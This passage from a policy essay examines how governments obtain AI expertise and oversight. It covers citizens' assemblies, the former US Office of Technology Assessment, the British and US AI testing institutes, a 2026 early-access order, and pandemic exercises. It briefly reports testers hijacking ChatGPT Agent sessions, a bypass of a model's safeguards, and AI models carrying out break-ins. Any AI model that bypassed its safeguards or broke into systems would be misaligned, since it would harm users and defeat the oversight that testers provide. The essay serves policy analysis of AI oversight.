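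However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, and a preference of 56% is not overwhelming. People also exchanged written opinions through the machine without talking to one another, so they had little chance to build the goodwill that developed in Dallas. Whoever runs the model could quietly favour some statements. Taiwan's software left much less room for this because it managed the conversation but left the arguments to people. A government that wanted AI to draft an assembly's conclusions could let participants compare drafts from several models. It could also publish the original opinions, with names removed, so outsiders could check the drafts against them.

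### When governments ignore the advice

An assembly can make good recommendations and still have no power to carry them out. In 2019 France asked 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They made 149, but he rejected three immediately and his government weakened many others. In 2021 the members met again and rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

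A government that changes an assembly's advice can also lose the vote, as happened in Ireland. In 2018 Irish voters legalised abortion by a large majority after a citizens' assembly had recommended it. A later assembly recommended that the constitution oblige the state to support care in families and communities. The government instead proposed that the state "strive" to support care within families, and 74% of voters rejected this weaker wording in March 2024. Voters had several reasons, including confusion about what the change would do, so the government might have lost even with the assembly's wording.

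In an experiment on how the wider public reacts to citizens' panels, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) described different ways of making a decision to about 3,100 people in Belgium. People supported the political system more when the government followed a panel's advice than when politicians decided alone, and least when the government rejected the advice. A government that only wants to look open to advice may therefore do better not to hold an assembly.

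*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes to solve the problem by giving permanent citizen assemblies binding power over rules for AI's role in culture, subject to review by the courts. This would stop ministers from ignoring the assemblies, but voters could not remove members who made a bad decision. Sahoo also expects AI to change faster than assemblies could meet, and so wants companies to get approval before releasing new kinds of cultural AI. That could delay useful products as well as harmful ones.

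The German-speaking region of Belgium has a more modest arrangement. Its parliament has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Elected politicians make the final decisions, but they must respond publicly to citizens' recommendations and explain any they reject.

### Who chooses the question

Organisers can steer an assembly by choosing its questions, reading material and experts. Taiwan's ministry had opened a centre for evaluating AI systems in December 2023, and it asked participants in a survey whether the centre should add standards for information integrity. About 88% said yes. Participants had no comparable chance to say whether the money would be better spent on the police. A committee that included critics of the ministry could have chosen the questions and approved the reading material.

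When a government asks citizens a narrow question, it is easier to notice if the government steers them towards an answer, and harder for the government to ignore the answer they give. In 2017, South Korea asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against the reactors, but 59.5% of the participants voted to finish them, and his government resumed construction. Taiwan asked broad questions about what platforms should do, and the government could fit the answers to a law it was already preparing.

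The drawback of narrow questions is that whoever writes them decides what is off the agenda. The Korean participants could not design a whole energy policy. For scam advertisements, an assembly could have chosen between specific rules, such as whether a platform should repay every victim or only those who lost money after it ignored a warning. Officials can estimate the cost of each option, but citizens are well placed to judge how platforms and individuals should share the risk.

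## Expertise inside government: the Office of Technology Assessment and the AI safety institutes

Officials have to work out what each proposed policy would do, but most governments employ few people who understand advanced AI. From 1972 to 1995 the US Congress had its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its reports were respected and sometimes influenced laws, but they were slow, and Congress closed the office to save about $22 million a year. Britain and the United States now have institutes that test AI models. Companies have fixed faults that the institutes found, but neither institute can demand access to a model or block its release. In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw two models, but apparently without a formal test by the government's own experts. Pandemic exercises held before COVID-19 show that even accurate warnings may achieve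 little if nobody has the money and the duty to act on them.

### What a government needs

State capacity is a government's ability to get information, hire experts and carry out its decisions. Suppose most of a country's banks rely on one AI model to detect fraud. To deal with the risk, the government has to know which banks use the model, information the supplier may regard as a trade secret. It also needs staff who can judge whether the banks' backup has the same weakness, a legal power to order a test or a change, and a senior official responsible for responding to what the staff find.

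The United States lacked that last link in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, experts had warned for more than a year that AI was about to reach this level. Yet the White House had to set up a task force in a hurry, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an improvised meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

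### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created OTA because the president's agencies employed most of the government's scientists. One congressman complained in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. The board's chair alternated between the two chambers.

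A typical report took the following route.

1. The chair of a congressional committee asked for a study. The board or OTA's director could also propose one.
2. The board decided whether to approve it.
3. OTA's staff gathered evidence with the help of contractors and a panel of outside experts and interested groups.
4. Other experts reviewed the draft.
5. OTA gave the report to Congress and the public at the same time. The report set out options and their likely effects, but did not recommend one.

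OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995, or $37 million in 2019 dollars according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress limited OTA to 143 permanent staff for the office's last decade, and contractors brought the total to around 200. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) counted about 50 publications a year, or roughly $440,000 per publication at the 1995 budget.

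Some of OTA's work clearly mattered. In 1983 it reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they could identify dishonest job applicants. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them to screen applicants, though trade unions had also campaigned for the ban. Other claims about OTA's influence are harder to assess. Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet by supporters, credits OTA's reports with a vital role in evaluating the Clean Air Act and the Foreign Assistance Act. Both laws are older than OTA, so it could only have influenced later changes to them. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* is more cautious, and finds that a report only "occasionally" had a clear effect on Congress.

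### Why Congress closed it

The most common complaint about OTA was that it was slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes voted before it appeared. At that pace, a study of chatbots begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have appeared in May 2024, more than a year after the release of GPT-4. OTA also gave briefings and wrote short memos, but in its early years some critics complained that it produced too many short analyses.

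The other damaging complaint was bias. In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who saw very little prospect of the near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles that President Reagan wanted. The Heritage Foundation accused OTA of trying to discredit the project and of disclosing sensitive information. Three outside reviewers chosen by OTA's director stood by the paper, and the United States never built such a shield, but OTA did not win over the project's supporters. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on missile defense "pernicious and distorted".

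After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they wanted to cut spending and began with Congress itself. Ron Packard, who led the effort in the House, admitted that OTA had done a good job but argued that other agencies could do the same work. An attempt to keep a smaller OTA inside the Congressional Research Service failed. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* argues that OTA's neutrality made it hard to defend, because an office that only supplied information looked replaceable.

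The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was difficult to replace. The head of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that taking on the work amid severe cuts was "not too feasible". The auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, began with a trial study in 2002 and completed 16 technology assessments by 2019. OTA had produced about 750 publications in a slightly longer period, although many were short papers. In 2019 the auditor opened a new science office, with plans to expand from 49 to 140 analysts. The House voted the same year to give OTA $6 million, but the final budget left the money out.

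### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator and relies on agreements with companies for early access to their models. By spring 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the department.

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows how quickly such findings can become outdated. Greenberg reported for the technology site Digit that the institute had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments, and that no model had spontaneously behaved harmfully. Within a year, AI companies had disclosed the break-ins by their own models that preceded the White House accord.

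The institute has also studied AI's effects on society. For the same report, it surveyed about 2,000 people in Britain and found that around a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year. Its researchers also worked on a 2025 study in *Science*, in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political questions with 19 AI models. The training methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An index of dependence or trust would need this kind of evidence, which companies have little commercial reason to publish.

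### The US centre

The American counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a center that tests models under voluntary agreements and focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center also compares American AI with foreign competitors and opposes foreign rules that it considers burdensome. Its remit does not include jobs, public trust or the concentration of power. It is also difficult for one small office to promote an industry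 abroad while judging its products at home.

In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its earlier ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The following month, the administration told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The pause may not have been complete, since NIST's website lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June.

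| | OTA in 1995 | British institute in 2026 | US centre in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | Congress | A government department | The Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House |
| Yearly budget | $22 million | About $80 million | $10 million, plus part of a loan |
| How it gets information | Its board could issue subpoenas | Companies' consent | Companies' consent |
| Power to stop a product | None | None | None |
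| Publication | To Congress and the public together | Regular reports | Mostly paused since June |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the US centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP also counts $5 million a year from a government technology loan, which brings the US total to $15 million. It estimates that the centre needs at least $26 million for a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The president requested $27 million for 2027, but made that request before Mythos came out.

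Most of the money would go to staff. IFP assumes a typical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and a total cost of about $350,000 per specialist. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 specialists and nothing else. The centre can pay senior researchers more by appointing them to special scientific posts. Britain adds an allowance to ordinary civil service pay, and its institute has advertised senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Leading AI companies often pay several times as much.

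A low budget can also make test results misleading. The British institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can underestimate a model's hacking abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model may fail at a task with $100 worth of computing but succeed with $10,000 worth, which a state-backed attacker could afford.

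### Political control and staff turnover

The US centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the administration dropped a plan for a former Anthropic researcher to run the centre. ABC News reports that the administration had hired and fired a director within days, and that the next one resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

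Supporters of the move think closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the president or the industry. With few published reports, outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening.

*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) provides good evidence that a change of ruling party can damage a public service. It compares schools in Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with schools in towns where it narrowly won. Such close results are partly luck, so the towns were otherwise similar. New ruling parties replaced many more school staff than re-elected ones, and pupils' test scores in their towns were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. That would move an average pupil down two or three places in a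 ranking of 100. The study found no such effect in schools in the same towns that the mayor did not control.

The loss was modest, and teaching is very different from testing AI. But a town can probably replace a head teacher more easily than the US centre can replace a specialist in AI-designed weapons. The Brazilian result supports rules that protect technical staff when the government changes but leave ministers free to change policy.

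### What the testers have changed

Some evidence suggests that companies act on the institutes' findings. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with another attack, the testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after tests by the two institutes.

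These accounts come from the companies, which had reason to advertise their cooperation. The fixes also protected their own customers and cost little. A harder test would be a finding that required a company to give up a profitable product or let a rival launch first, and there is no public example of that from either institute.

The institutes also depend on the companies they test for access. A company annoyed by a critical report could delay access to its next model or provide a weaker version. No public case shows this happening, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice. The AI Security Institute has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These recruits know how the models work, but they may judge former colleagues leniently or hope to return to better-paid jobs in industry. Rules against assessing a recent employer would help, but would exclude some of the few people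 qualified to do the work.

The centre could also come to depend on companies for money. IFP supports a bill to set up a foundation through which companies and charities could fund parts of NIST, though it wants Congress to keep paying for the centre's core work. A company that can withdraw a donation has influence over the recipient, much as it has over the auditors it must hire under the White House accord. A compulsory levy on large AI developers would avoid that problem. OpenAI has asked for more money for the centre, perhaps because it values good tests or because it prefers a friendly tester to a strict regulator.

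### Early access or a licence

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on government access to the most capable models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

1. Agencies develop a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, decides which models exceed it.
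2. A developer can ask whether its model is covered.
3. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, for instance from companies that run critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. NIST, the centre's parent, has only a consulting role.

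Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and its public version, Fable, and the company had to withdraw both. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the trigger was apparently a warning from Amazon about a way to bypass the model's safeguards, not a formal test. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI got approval for a wide release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

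The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same view. Just Security, a law journal, argues that the order creates no licence and that courts would quickly block one without a basis in statute.

OpenAI could probably have refused the request lawfully, but it had just seen the government disable a competitor's products. The resulting delay came without the protections that usually come with a licence, such as published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal. The government finished the details of the scheme in early August and kept them secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, have since asked for basic facts about it. Conner asks whether companies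 may still share their models with foreign governments. If they may not, Britain's institute could lose its early access to American models, however good its staff are.

RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. GPT-5.6 was delayed by only 12 days, so the harm was small in that case. Companies may find it harder to plan around a possible sudden ban than around a fixed wait of a few weeks.

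### What pandemic exercises found

Governments can look for gaps in their plans by rehearsing a disaster. In October 2016, about 950 people from British government, health and emergency services took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and resources were not sufficient. One concern was whether care homes and home carers could cope if hospitals discharged patients early to free beds.

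In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes in a month, many without a COVID-19 test. Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 flu pandemic exercise, had produced 22 detailed lessons, but officials had fully dealt with only eight of them by June 2020, according to evidence heard by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. One reason was that the government had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Some of the work was useful, as the government based the Coronavirus Act 2020 on emergency legislation that officials had drafted for a flu pandemic.

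The United States ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In its scenario, travellers brought a flu virus from China that infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Federal agencies disagreed about who was in charge, states received confusing requests, and the country could not make enough masks, ventilators and medicines. All of these problems returned in 2020. The draft report was ready in October 2019, three months before the first confirmed American case of COVID-19. That left little time to fix the problems, whereas Britain had had more than three years.

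Both exercises produced good predictions about hospitals and supplies, but both were based on flu. Planners therefore paid little attention to mass testing and contact tracing, which mattered much more against COVID-19. An AI exercise could have the same weakness if it rehearsed only a cyberattack, when the real crisis might be a sudden loss of office jobs or a fault in a model that many agencies share. Several cheaper exercises, each covering a crisis with a different cause, would be safer than one very detailed exercise.

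In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) suggests a way to connect exercises to decisions. A public body would keep a list of possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would name the event that triggers action, the action and the money set aside for it. The public body would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, such as a hospital depending on a backup model that its supplier planned to switch off in the same emergency. Companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

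Such a register could have helped with Cygnus by keeping an unfunded promise about care homes visible for three years. But companies prefer to keep their options open, and a badly chosen trigger would cause false alarms or come too late. Mengesha proposes that a panel of independent experts with rotating membership choose the crises, so that industry would find it harder to control the list. A minister could still ignore the register unless parliament could see it.

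### Authority and its dangers

A sceptic could conclude that expertise without authority changes little, and the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lends some support to this view. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. More testing staff would not provide those incentives.

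OTA had no power over companies, but it influenced laws because it worked for the people who could pass them. Advisers can have an effect if someone with authority has asked the question and has to answer in public. In the withdrawal of Mythos and Fable, by contrast, the government had the authority to act but apparently no agreed test for when to use it, so nobody outside government could judge whether the ban was justified or when it should end.

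Giving the state more power over AI also adds to structural risk. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any checkpoint for new models will become a political weapon for a later administration. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to one party's campaign but not the other's. The order also creates a less obvious danger, because the NSA has its own uses for the hacking abilities it tests. Up to 30 days of early access could help it protect the country but also give it a head start in spying. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about a state that depends less on its people applies especially to a security agency that gets the best models first and in secret.

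Governments could limit this danger by separating testing from the power to block a release. A technical institute could have a legal right to test the most capable models, while a minister could suspend a release for a short, fixed period and would have to publish the reasons. The Center for American Progress wants any such restriction to be temporary and open to challenge in court, and suggests that Congress might be able to overturn it. Some details of a dangerous ability would have to stay secret, but a judge could see them in private.

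Congress would also need its own experts, or it would have to rely on the agencies it was supposed to check. In August 2026 members could only ask why the centre's reports had stopped. Congress could revive OTA without a new law, because it removed the office's money in 1995 but never repealed the act that created it. A new OTA could answer urgent questions in short memos and keep full studies for slower changes, such as the effect of AI on jobs or on the balance of power between companies and the state. Its board could demand documents from AI companies by a majority vote. Each party holds six of the 12 votes, so a majority would need votes from both parties. This would make it harder to use the power against a political enemy, but it would also let either party protect a friendly company.
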